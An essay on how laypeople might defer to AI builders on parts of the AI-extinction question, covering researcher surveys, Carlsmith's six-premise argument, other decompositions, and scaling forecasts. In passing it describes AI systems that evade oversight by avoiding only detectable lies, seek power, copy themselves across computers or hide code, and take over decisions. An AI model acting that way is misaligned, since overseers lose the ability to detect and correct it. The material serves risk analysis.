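# Splitting AI risk into subquestions to find where builders' knowledge counts

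## Builders, deference and the case for deferring in part

Partial deference means splitting a large, uncertain claim into smaller questions, relying on experts where their work gives them evidence, and looking elsewhere for the rest. It does not require accepting or rejecting the experts' verdict on the whole claim. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), the claim is usually that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The experts are builders, people whose work is to design, train or test advanced AI systems.

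Such a method is needed because leading AI builders disagree about the risk, and outsiders have no obvious way to settle the disagreement. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun wrote a review of deep learning together in 2015 and shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio among the signatories of a 2023 statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. LeCun has publicly dismissed such fears for years. A layperson who decides to trust the most eminent builders gets opposite answers, and comparing credentials does not help, because the three have similar ones.

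### What deferring involves

Deferring to someone means adopting their probability for a claim because they hold it, without checking their reasons. For example, the philosopher Adam Elga writes in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) that if the local weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 60%, he does too. Partial deference means deferring to a group on some subquestions of a claim but not on others.

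A small example shows the difference. Let A be the claim that by 2050 companies build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work. Let B be the claim that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2050, and suppose for simplicity that B cannot happen without A. Ask a builder directly about B and she answers 10%. That is her overall judgment, the probability she gives to the whole claim without splitting it. Ask her in pieces and she gives A 80%, and B 12.5% on the assumption that A comes true. The second figure is a conditional probability, written P(B|A), and the pieces fit together by multiplication:

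P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) = 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.10

Another builder also says 10%, but gets there from P(A) = 0.2 and P(B|A) = 0.5. Someone who defers to either builder's overall judgment ends up at 10% without learning that the two disagree about both P(A) and P(B|A). Someone who defers in part might take the first builder's 80% for P(A), since A is largely about technology she works on. P(B|A) depends heavily on what firms, governments and armies do, so they consult other people about it and settle on, say, 5%. Their answer is 0.8 × 0.05, or 4%. If those other people had persuaded them of 40%, the answer would be 32%, so deferring in part can raise the estimate as well as lower it.

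### Taking the builders' number

The best-known number of this kind comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. One version of a question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts how headlines in January 2024 simplified this to say that researchers saw a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

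The mean answer, 16.2%, is about three times the median of 5% because some respondents gave very high numbers, and 47% of those who saw this question gave 10% or more. Individual respondents were often torn as well. Across the survey, 68% thought good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. So the field has no single opinion to adopt. Averaging the answers may not solve this, because relying on several experts at once has formal problems of its own, as Bradley shows in *Learning from Others*.

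The respondents' disagreement matters more because the question is mostly far from their work. A researcher who trains image classifiers has to form a view about corporate competition, military planning and whether societies recover from large shocks before estimating the probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack both forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

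The answers also changed with the wording. The combined forecast reached even odds in 2047 for machines outperforming people at every *task*, but only in 2116 for machines being able to take over every *occupation*. These are nearly the same event, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, though the two sets of questions also had different lead-ins. If people had solid evidence about the date, a change in wording should not shift their answers by seventy years.

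In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Katja Grace answers the charge that worried researchers were overrepresented in the sample. Only 10.3% of respondents called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, and those who had thought about the subject little or very little gave the same 5% median as everybody else. This answers the charge well, but it is less reassuring for someone deciding whether to defer. The researchers who had thought little about the subject could at most recall it coming up in conversation a few times, and it is hard to see what evidence from their work could have led them to 5%.

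The format of a question also affected the answers, even when the subject was the technology itself. In the preprint of the survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) compare two ways of asking when machines will outperform people at every task. The forecast reached even odds in 17 years when the survey fixed the probability and asked for the number of years, but in 34 years when it fixed the number of years and asked for the probability. This difference should make us less confident that people who publish in AI can reliably predict its future.

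In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London object that the 2023 survey treats respondents as having "privileged access to relevant knowledge" and so hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. In mid-2024 they asked AI researchers a different question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and analysed answers from 4,260 of them. About 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation. Karanam, who coded the replies, writes that their value lay "not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about how people close to the technology see its risks.

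The 3% and the 5% are not directly comparable because the surveys asked different questions. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. Both samples also have weaknesses. AI Impacts puts the UCL response rate at 4%, against 15% for its own survey, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. Neither team sampled builders in the strict sense. Both recruited people who had published papers, and 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, often far removed from the companies that train the largest systems.

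The UCL objection seems right about prediction, but the 2023 numbers still have some value. Grace argues that people had often assumed nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and that the survey refuted this. She adds that policy rests on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. She is right on both points. The survey is good evidence that concern is widespread in the field, but weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

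In the UCL data, 5% of researchers who think artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across the board) is inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who do not. This correlation does not establish a cause, but it is what one would expect if views about catastrophe depend partly on a narrower view about where the technology is going. That narrower view can be examined separately.

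### Setting the builders aside

Many builders have money or reputation at stake, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise skepticism toward anyone who assesses a technology while holding a financial or political interest in it. That is a good reason to discount builders' verdict on AI risk, but a much weaker reason to ignore their reports of what happened in a training run, because other people with access can often check those reports.

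Builders also see things that outsiders do not, such as failed experiments, behavior that appeared during training and disappeared before release, and unpublished test results. O'Donovan and colleagues expect companies to take over more of AI research and to encourage secrecy about it. If they are right, outsiders will find it harder to rely on their own reading instead of builders' testimony.

Laypeople who don't defer to experts have to fall back on their own overall judgment of the risk. Kestin and Soares polled the audience of a one-hour public event at Harvard in March 2026, at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin put counterarguments. Of the 15 attendees who had previously heard only a little about AI risk, nine raised their estimate of it afterwards and none lowered it; the average rise was 12 percentage points. Of the ten who called themselves experts,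 none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups are tiny, and everyone in the room had chosen to attend. Still, an overall judgment that moves 12 points in an evening is a poor alternative to expert opinion.

### More evidence, or better judgment

Part of the difficulty is that "expert" covers two strengths, which the philosopher Ned Hall distinguishes in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*. A *database-expert* deserves deference because she has more information, and an *analyst-expert* because she is better at judging what a given body of information shows. A builder who has watched hundreds of training runs is a database-expert on how models behave in training. A superforecaster, a generalist with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, may have no special knowledge of AI but still be the better analyst.

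The two strengths call for different kinds of deference. If an adviser has all of my information and more, I can simply adopt her probability, as Elga does with the forecaster. If I know something she doesn't, her probability is out of date from where I stand, and I should ask what she would think if she knew it too. Write P for my probabilities, P′ for hers, H for the claim and X for my extra information. The rule is then:

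P(H | she has P′) = P′(H | X)

Suppose the builder who said 10% has not heard that the major powers have just agreed to inspect one another's data centers. When told to assume this, she lowers her estimate to 3%. The layperson should do the same only if she is a good judge of what inspection agreements achieve. Nothing in her work makes her one, even if she is excellent at analyzing loss curves.

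The standard rules for deferring to experts run into trouble because experts are often unsure how far they deserve to be trusted. *Deference done better*, a more recent paper, offers a practical check by proposing that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their opinions in place of your own. Most people would happily use a builder's probabilities to decide which safety test to run on a new model, but far fewer would use them to decide whether to sign the treaty.

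### Trespassing

Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, calls experts who ignore this limit epistemic trespassers. They are competent to judge matters in one field but pass judgment in another where they are not. His leading example is Linus Pauling, the chemist and double Nobel laureate who insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines expertise as having enough relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it, and a trespasser may lack either.

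Ballantyne doubts the natural defense that clever people reason well anywhere, citing psychological research on whether skills transfer between subjects. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve a puzzle about warfare with the same underlying structure.

An expert can trespass without arrogance, because many questions belong to several fields at once. Ballantyne calls these questions hybridized. A plainer term is *mixed questions*, meaning those whose answers need two or more kinds of knowledge. "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe?" is an extremely mixed question. It even involves values, since someone has to decide how much loss of human control counts as drastic. *What do experts know* warns that what passes for expert opinion often includes such elements from outside the expert's domain.

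Ballantyne thinks that trespassers should usually either acquire the missing expertise or give confident answers only to narrower questions within their own field. The second option is close to partial deference, except that the expert, rather than the listener, limits which questions her expertise covers. He also lets experts speak conditionally. A builder can stay within her field by saying "if companies give these systems broad autonomy, oversight will probably fail in this particular way" and leaving others to judge whether companies will do so. Her statement can then be used to estimate a conditional probability.

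But he is not sure that the retreat always works. A metaphysician might set aside whether people have free will and ask only whether freedom is compatible with determinism. But that narrower question is also mixed, because it draws on the philosophy of science and on experiments about people's intuitions. Similarly, a question about AI that looks purely technical may also depend on economics.

A layperson who splits AI risk into subquestions is also trespassing, in every field those subquestions involve. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that trespassing is defensible more often than most philosophers have recognized, provided the trespasser has a well-tuned sense of how and to whom to defer. Most of the work in partial deference is making those judgments.

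### The method and its assumptions

In outline there are four steps.

1. Split the claim into subquestions whose answers together settle it, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did when he set out an argument for AI catastrophe in six premises.
2. Sort the subquestions by who has purchase on them. A group has purchase on a question when its work gives it evidence on that question that others lack. Builders will have purchase on some, economists or historians on others, and perhaps nobody on a few.
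3. Judge each subquestion, deferring to builders only where they have purchase. Every estimate has to assume that the earlier parts of the chain came true; P(B|A) is the figure to ask for, and P(B) alone is the wrong one.
4. Recombine the answers, in the simplest case by multiplying them.

This argument rests on two assumptions, and neither is obviously true. One is that builders know more than other people about the technical parts and nothing special about the rest. But builders may forecast their own technology poorly, as the gap of about seventy years between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts suggests. They may also know a good deal about matters that are not technical, such as how their employer decides that a model is ready for release.

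The other assumption is that a builder's answers to the subquestions, once combined, reflect her overall judgment. A direct answer of 10% may draw on experience that doesn't fit into someone else's subquestions, so her answers to them would leave some of it out. Or she may estimate each step in a long chain slightly too low, so that their product is a number she would have rejected if asked about the overall risk directly.

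## Splitting a catastrophe claim and sorting its parts

There are many ways to split the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and the choice affects both the final probability estimate and how much builders can contribute to that estimate. The best-known split is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It covers one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with the wrong goals permanently take power from people by 2070.

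### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. And their models of the world are reasonably accurate about what gaining power over people would lead to. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. His premises, with the probability he gave each, are:

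1. *Feasibility (65%).* By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. *Incentives (80%).* There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. *Alignment difficulty (40%).* It is much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. *Damage (65%).* Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, with a large impact, such as more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
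5. *Disempowerment (40%).* This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. *Catastrophe (95%).* That loss is an existential catastrophe, which for Carlsmith means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity.

Every percentage after the first is conditional on all the earlier premises. The chain rule of probability combines them:

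P(all six) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1–2) × P(4|1–3) × P(5|1–4) × P(6|1–5)

= 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

The rule is exact and does not require the premises to be independent. But it works only if people supply conditional probabilities, which is hard. For example, to estimate the probability of premise 4, a builder who is confident that alignment will be easy has to imagine that she was wrong about premise 3 and then ask how much damage would follow. Carlsmith warns that people may not adjust enough when they do this, and so may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

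In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to above 10%. He didn't say in his note which premises had changed, so readers can't tell which experts to ask about the revision. He could have doubled the total by raising alignment difficulty alone from 40% to 80%, or by raising both alignment difficulty and disempowerment to about 57%. People who train AI systems could help check a change to alignment difficulty. Checking a change to disempowerment would also require people who know how governments behave in emergencies.

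Carlsmith wants readers to treat all these numbers as very tentative. He also considers the total a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could still happen even if one premise is false.

### Two other ways to split it

The economists Growiec and Prettner use four parts instead of six in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They write about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people.

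- p1 is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- p2 is the probability that it then takes over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer intervene.
- p3 is the probability that an AI which has taken over has goals that conflict with the long-run flourishing of humanity.
- p4 is the probability that an AI whose goals were right at first fails to correct them when circumstances change.

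They count both extinction and permanent disempowerment as doom. Since it can come about through bad goals or through good goals that go wrong later, the formula adds two products:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If all four probabilities are 50%, the answer is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. If transformative AI is certain to arrive, takeover and bad goals each have a 30% chance, and p4 stays at 50%, the answer is 9% + 10.5%, or about 20%. Growiec and Prettner offer these numbers as illustrations. They knew of no study that had asked experts for p1 to p4, although superforecasters have given their own probabilities for Carlsmith's premises.

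Growiec and Prettner argue that companies will voluntarily hand over decisions to AI, because those that keep slow human managers in charge will lose to competitors that don't. Takeover in their scheme therefore doesn't require an AI that grabs power, and p2 is largely an economic question. In Carlsmith's argument, people lose control because AI systems misbehave, so whether that happens looks more like a question for builders.

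The order of the parts also changes what a builder has to estimate. Suppose she thinks that 20% of transformative AI systems would have bad goals. Suppose also that systems with bad goals take over 90% of the time, and systems with good goals 30% of the time. Then 18% of all systems have bad goals and take over, and 24% have good goals and take over. Systems with bad goals therefore account for 43% of takeovers (18/42), which is the value of p3 in the formula. A layperson who used the builder's 20% for p3 would be deferring to her answer to a different question.

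Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity could survive. These three philosophers describe four routes:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau:* humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment:* extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
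- *Oversight:* people can reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply together each route's probability of failing, given that the earlier routes have failed. If every route has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. An optimist who gives every route a 90% chance gets a risk of one in ten thousand, and a pessimist who gives every route a 10% chance gets 66%. The pessimist's risk is more than 6,500 times the optimist's, although their answers to each question differ only by a factor of nine.

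They think this approach puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk, who must explain how humanity survives. To keep the risk below 5%, for example, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must be at least 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work. The published reply *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* describes this as flipping the usual reasoning, since a decision-maker starts from the strong assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity. The approach also reverses the effect of caution about speculative claims. A person who hesitates to give high probabilities to any story about the future will get a low risk from Carlsmith's premises and a high one from the survival stories.

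The number of questions also affects the estimate. Someone with no opinions about AI who answers 50% to every question would get a risk of 1.6% from Carlsmith's premises, 6.25% from the survival stories, and 19% from Growiec and Prettner's formula. These differences come from how the claim is split, not from anything about AI. Critics of long arguments therefore worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and giving each too low a probability. Carlsmith knew of this problem and added an appendix that includes versions with fewer premises and versions that ask about things going well.

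The totals are not directly comparable because the three splits measure different events. Carlsmith stops at 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues look ahead a few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of meaningful human choice. They do not count a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people much freedom in their private lives, which Carlsmith would probably count as disempowerment.

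For partial deference, the best split divides the claim most neatly among different kinds of experts. The survival stories do this well at the start, since scientific barriers and political bans are plainly matters for different experts. Carlsmith's premises do it better at the end, where he separates whether people lose power from how bad that would be. His premises are the most useful of the three splits for sorting, though premise 3 is hard to assign.

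### When builders have purchase

Builders' work is more likely to help them answer a subquestion if it gives them fast, clear feedback on the subject and if the system in question is like those they have handled.

The emphasis on feedback comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied the impressive instincts of fire commanders. They expected to disagree about whether to trust professional intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had a good chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unambiguous feedback.

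Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though they couldn't at first explain how. Stock pickers don't meet them, because any reliable public cue would already have moved the price. Long-term political forecasters don't either. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated experts made no better forecasts of this kind than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task itself is impossible.

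Both kinds of judgment can occur in one job. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the norm. Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Similarly, a builder who predicts that a change to a training run will improve a model's test scores finds out within days or weeks whether she was right, but she may never find out if she predicts that governments will contain a dangerous AI. Kahneman and Klein find that people cannot reliably tell their sound intuitions from their unsound ones, so her confidence is a poor guide to which of her predictions to trust.

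These conditions apply to hunches, not to measurements that others can check. But on many questions about future AI, a trained hunch is all anyone can offer.

Even fast and clear feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein borrow an example from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who calls environments with misleading feedback *wicked*. An early twentieth-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands, which infected them and made his hunches come true. Builders who work on alignment may face a similar problem. Carlsmith points out that penalizing a system for lying may train it only to avoid lies that people would detect. He also expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehavior people will catch. A builder could then see fewer and fewer failures and become more confident while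 the underlying problem stayed the same.

The question about similar systems matters because the most important premises concern AI that could overpower humanity, and no builder has handled a system like that. *Science and trans-science* (Weinberg, 1972) describes the same difficulty in older technologies. Engineers can test a full-size jet engine before selling it, but they can't do this with a giant dam or a new type of large nuclear reactor, so they have to extrapolate from smaller or different ones. AI builders also extrapolate when they use today's models to judge much more capable ones, and their experience counts for less the further they extrapolate.

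### Questions that nobody's work can answer

Weinberg, a nuclear physicist, coined the term *trans-scientific* for questions that people can state in scientific terms but cannot answer with science. One of his examples is whether a very low dose of radiation harms mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems would raise their mutation rate by half a percent. Confirming this directly at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 8 billion mice.

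Premise 3 leads to a similar problem, because the safe system it describes would not seek power on any input it encountered. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its model misbehaves in fewer than one in a billion conversations. By standard statistics, the company would need about three billion test conversations without a failure, and those conversations would have to resemble real use. Failures this rare could matter for a model with a billion users.

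A question may be trans-scientific for reasons other than expense. Some subjects are too variable, as when President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do during the Cuban missile crisis. Other questions are about values. Carlsmith's argument contains all of these difficulties, since disempowerment depends on what particular governments and companies do under pressure, and premise 6 depends on what makes a future good. Weinberg thinks scientists' opinions on such questions should carry less weight than they do where rigorous evidence supports them.

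Weinberg also gives an early example of sorting the parts of a technological controversy, the American debate in the early 1970s over whether to build a supersonic airliner. He considered it settled science that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of the plane's exhaust on the ozone layer was less certain, and he thought formal hearings with opposing experts could help with that question. Whether to go ahead on the evidence available was a political decision, since it meant weighing the plane against other uses of the money.

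In a letter to *Minerva*, the journal that published the paper, a reader objected that Weinberg had mixed up questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. AI builders face both kinds of question. They can say little now about whether an AI system has hidden goals, but they may one day have reliable ways to detect them. They will not learn from such an advance how bad it would be for humanity to lose power.

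### Which builders to ask

Builders specialize, so even a technical question may lie outside the work of most of them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety research. A third knew at most the name of the alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as protecting themselves. The abstract reports that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

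These gaps are surprising because premises 3 and 4 depend heavily on instrumental convergence, but other results from the same survey make them less damning. Of the respondents, 41% were unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a standard tool of machine learning, so many were simply specialists in something else. About half agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so some may know the idea without knowing its name.

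Respondents who knew the concepts held different views from those who didn't. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Worrying about AI could also lead people to read about its dangers, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. The survey had a response rate of about 10%, only 16% of respondents worked in industry, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship program that funded it.

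The people who know the most about alignment are therefore the small group who train models to behave well and test whether they do. Many of them probably chose this work because they were worried about AI risk. Carlsmith admits to a similar problem, that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. This is a good reason to rely on such people for what they have measured and to be more careful with their overall estimates.

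### What the disputes are about

If builders' main advantage is knowing facts that others don't, it matters how often disagreements in the debate are about facts. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to find out by analyzing the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show that has featured many prominent AI researchers and executives. The September 2026 revision of the study, first released in December 2025, covers 493 episodes. Two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. A third, GPT-4.1, combined the results.

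The models sorted the premises into five types. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. The table shows each type's share of root disagreements and its share of all premises. The examples come from the arguments of LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI cannot be controlled in the long run.

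| Type of premise | Example | Share of root disagreements | Share of all premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A personal AI assistant would block manipulative AI as a spam filter blocks junk mail | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely | 19.0% | 38.6% |
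| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | Controlling superintelligence forever amounts to building a perpetual motion machine | 4.1% | 5.5% |

Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Guests mention current facts all the time but seldom disagree about them. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

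This evidence is useful but has limits. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. But the main finding also depends on how the models classified the disagreements, which is a harder task. Podcast guests often leave their values unstated, so the models inferred many of them. Koçak and colleagues note that an earlier project, in which opposing experts debated for months, likewise found that values were not the main source of conflict.

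The rarity of factual disputes on a podcast is weak evidence against partial deference, even though builders' private knowledge of current facts would settle few of the disputes. People can only argue about facts they have heard of. An unpublished test result that neither guest knows about would not come up as a disagreement, but it might change both of their forecasts.

A premise's type also doesn't determine which experts to ask, which depends on the premise's subject. LeCun argues that AI breakthroughs will spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy argues that an AI able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, making its behavior impossible to guarantee. Both claims are causal, but LeCun's is mostly about how industries work and Yampolskiy's is mostly about computer science. Knowing a premise's type still helps in deciding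 what evidence would settle a dispute about it.

### Sorting Carlsmith's premises

The next table sorts the six premises by subject. Some placements are debatable, and all could change as builders gain experience with more capable systems.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Kind | What builders learn from their work | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 65% | Mostly technical | How AI improves with more computing power and better methods | Whether investors will keep paying |
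| 2. Incentives | 80% | Economic | What customers want, and how their employer makes decisions | How competition and regulation affect the whole economy |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | Mixed | How well training controls behavior | Which flaws buyers will accept |
| 4. Damage | 65% | Mixed | How systems fail in tests and early use | How much authority users will give them |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | Strategic | Whether a developer can detect and stop a misbehaving system | How governments, armies and markets would respond |
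| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | Philosophical | Little or nothing | What makes a future good or bad |

Builders have the strongest claim to deference on the feasibility premise, and Carlsmith's 65% now looks low. Growiec and Prettner list forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, ranging from 2027 to 2047. All are well before 2070, and transformative AI is a higher bar than an APS system. Replacing 65% with 95% would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 7.5%.

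Disempowerment is mainly a strategic question, but builders know something about its early stages. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a lab notices that an AI has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Builders are well placed to say how often they would catch this. In another, an AI has already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. What happens then depends on the world's cyberdefenses and on how quickly governments cooperate, and training models doesn't teach people about either.

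The sorting also shows how far builders alone could move the total. If they established premises 1, 3 and 4 beyond doubt and the other three kept Carlsmith's values, the total would rise to 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 30%. Raising it further would require new evidence about incentives or disempowerment. Builders could lower the total by a larger factor. If they found a cheap and reliable way to align APS systems, and the probability of alignment difficulty fell from 40% to 4%, the total would drop to about 0.5%.

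### Why alignment difficulty is a mixed question

Alignment difficulty sounds like the most technical premise of all. But Carlsmith is comparing how hard it is to build two kinds of system, and one of them has to be attractive enough for someone to deploy. The premise therefore contains several smaller questions:

- Can developers give a system the goals they intend? Builders can run experiments on this, at least with current systems.
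- Would tests reveal a system that seeks power? Builders run the tests, but the results may mislead them.
- How much does the safer system cost, in money or in lost ability? Builders can measure this cost, which researchers call the *alignment tax*.
- Would customers and companies accept that cost? This depends on competition, liability and regulation, so economists and lawyers may know more.
- What situations will the system face after release? That depends on its users, and on anyone who tries to abuse it.

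Imagine that a safer system costs 10% more to run than a riskier one that seems equally good. A hospital that fears lawsuits might pay the difference, while a company in a price war might not, especially if the riskier system has caused no trouble so far. The technical facts are the same for both buyers, but only the company finds the riskier system attractive. A builder who has measured the 10% perfectly still can't say how many buyers would pay it.

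One solution is to split the premise again, so that each expert answers a question nearer to their own field. A builder might give a 60% chance that safe APS systems will cost substantially more than risky ones. An economist might then give a 70% chance that, if safe systems do cost that much more, risky ones will remain attractive to deploy. Multiplying the two gives 42%, close to Carlsmith's 40%.

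The new questions are still somewhat mixed, because the cost of a safe system depends partly on the price of computer chips. As Ballantyne found with free will, narrowing a question doesn't always bring it within one field. Each further split also adds another number to multiply, which could be set too low. Splitting a premise again is worthwhile if the new parts would go to different experts, but if the same builder would answer them all, it is better to ask her the original question.

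## Whether scaling continues: what builders can forecast

Carlsmith's feasibility premise depends heavily on scaling, which means improving AI systems by using more computing power (*compute*), data and money. The question of whether scaling will continue has several parts. More compute has to keep improving performance, and companies have to get enough chips, electricity, data and money. AI may also speed up its own development, which could make up for shortages elsewhere.

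Because of that last possibility, the parts do not form a chain like Carlsmith's premises. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats AI capabilities as a matter of *effective compute*:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

Effective compute is training compute times a multiplier for better algorithms and designs, which get more out of each calculation. Suppose training compute and the multiplier both triple every year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If an electricity shortage stopped training compute from growing, effective compute would still triple every year. A layperson who multiplied the probability of enough electricity by the probability of better algorithms, as if scaling needed both, would underestimate the chance that scaling continues.

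### What a scaling law can predict

Builders can test directly whether compute still buys performance. When they train a series of models with more and more compute, the results tend to follow a *scaling law*, a formula that links compute to a model's errors. A simple version is:

L(C) = E + k × C^(−a)

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because no model can predict text perfectly. Builders estimate E, k and a by training small models and fitting a curve to the results.

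Suppose E is 1.7, a is 0.05, and a company's current model has a loss of 2.7. More compute can then remove at most 1.0 of that loss. Using ten times as much compute multiplies the removable part by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which brings the loss down to 2.59. Using a hundred times as much brings it down to 2.49. Returns diminish steeply but predictably, and halving the removable part would take about a million times as much compute.

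A builder who has fitted such a curve to cheap training runs can forecast the loss of a much more expensive one, and she learns within months whether she was right. These are close to the conditions under which Kahneman and Klein trust professional judgment. Outsiders can learn the formula but lack the latest data points.

But the forecast covers only how well a model predicts text. Builders can't tell from a drop in loss from 2.7 to 2.59 whether the model can now plan a cyberattack or run a laboratory. Companies also increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, and the forecast doesn't cover this. The research group Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability began to improve faster around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It cautioned that the speedup may be limited to tasks such as programming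 and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and so supply the reward.

### From loss to the length of tasks

The best-known measure of what models can do is the *time horizon*, which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its staff count as builders because testing advanced systems is their work, though they are outside the companies. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, they first estimate how long each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, takes a human expert. They then fit a curve for each model that relates this time to the model's chance of success. In its simplest form the curve is:

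P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one, so its 80% time horizon is two hours. Forecasters use both figures, and confusing them can make a model look several times more capable than it is.

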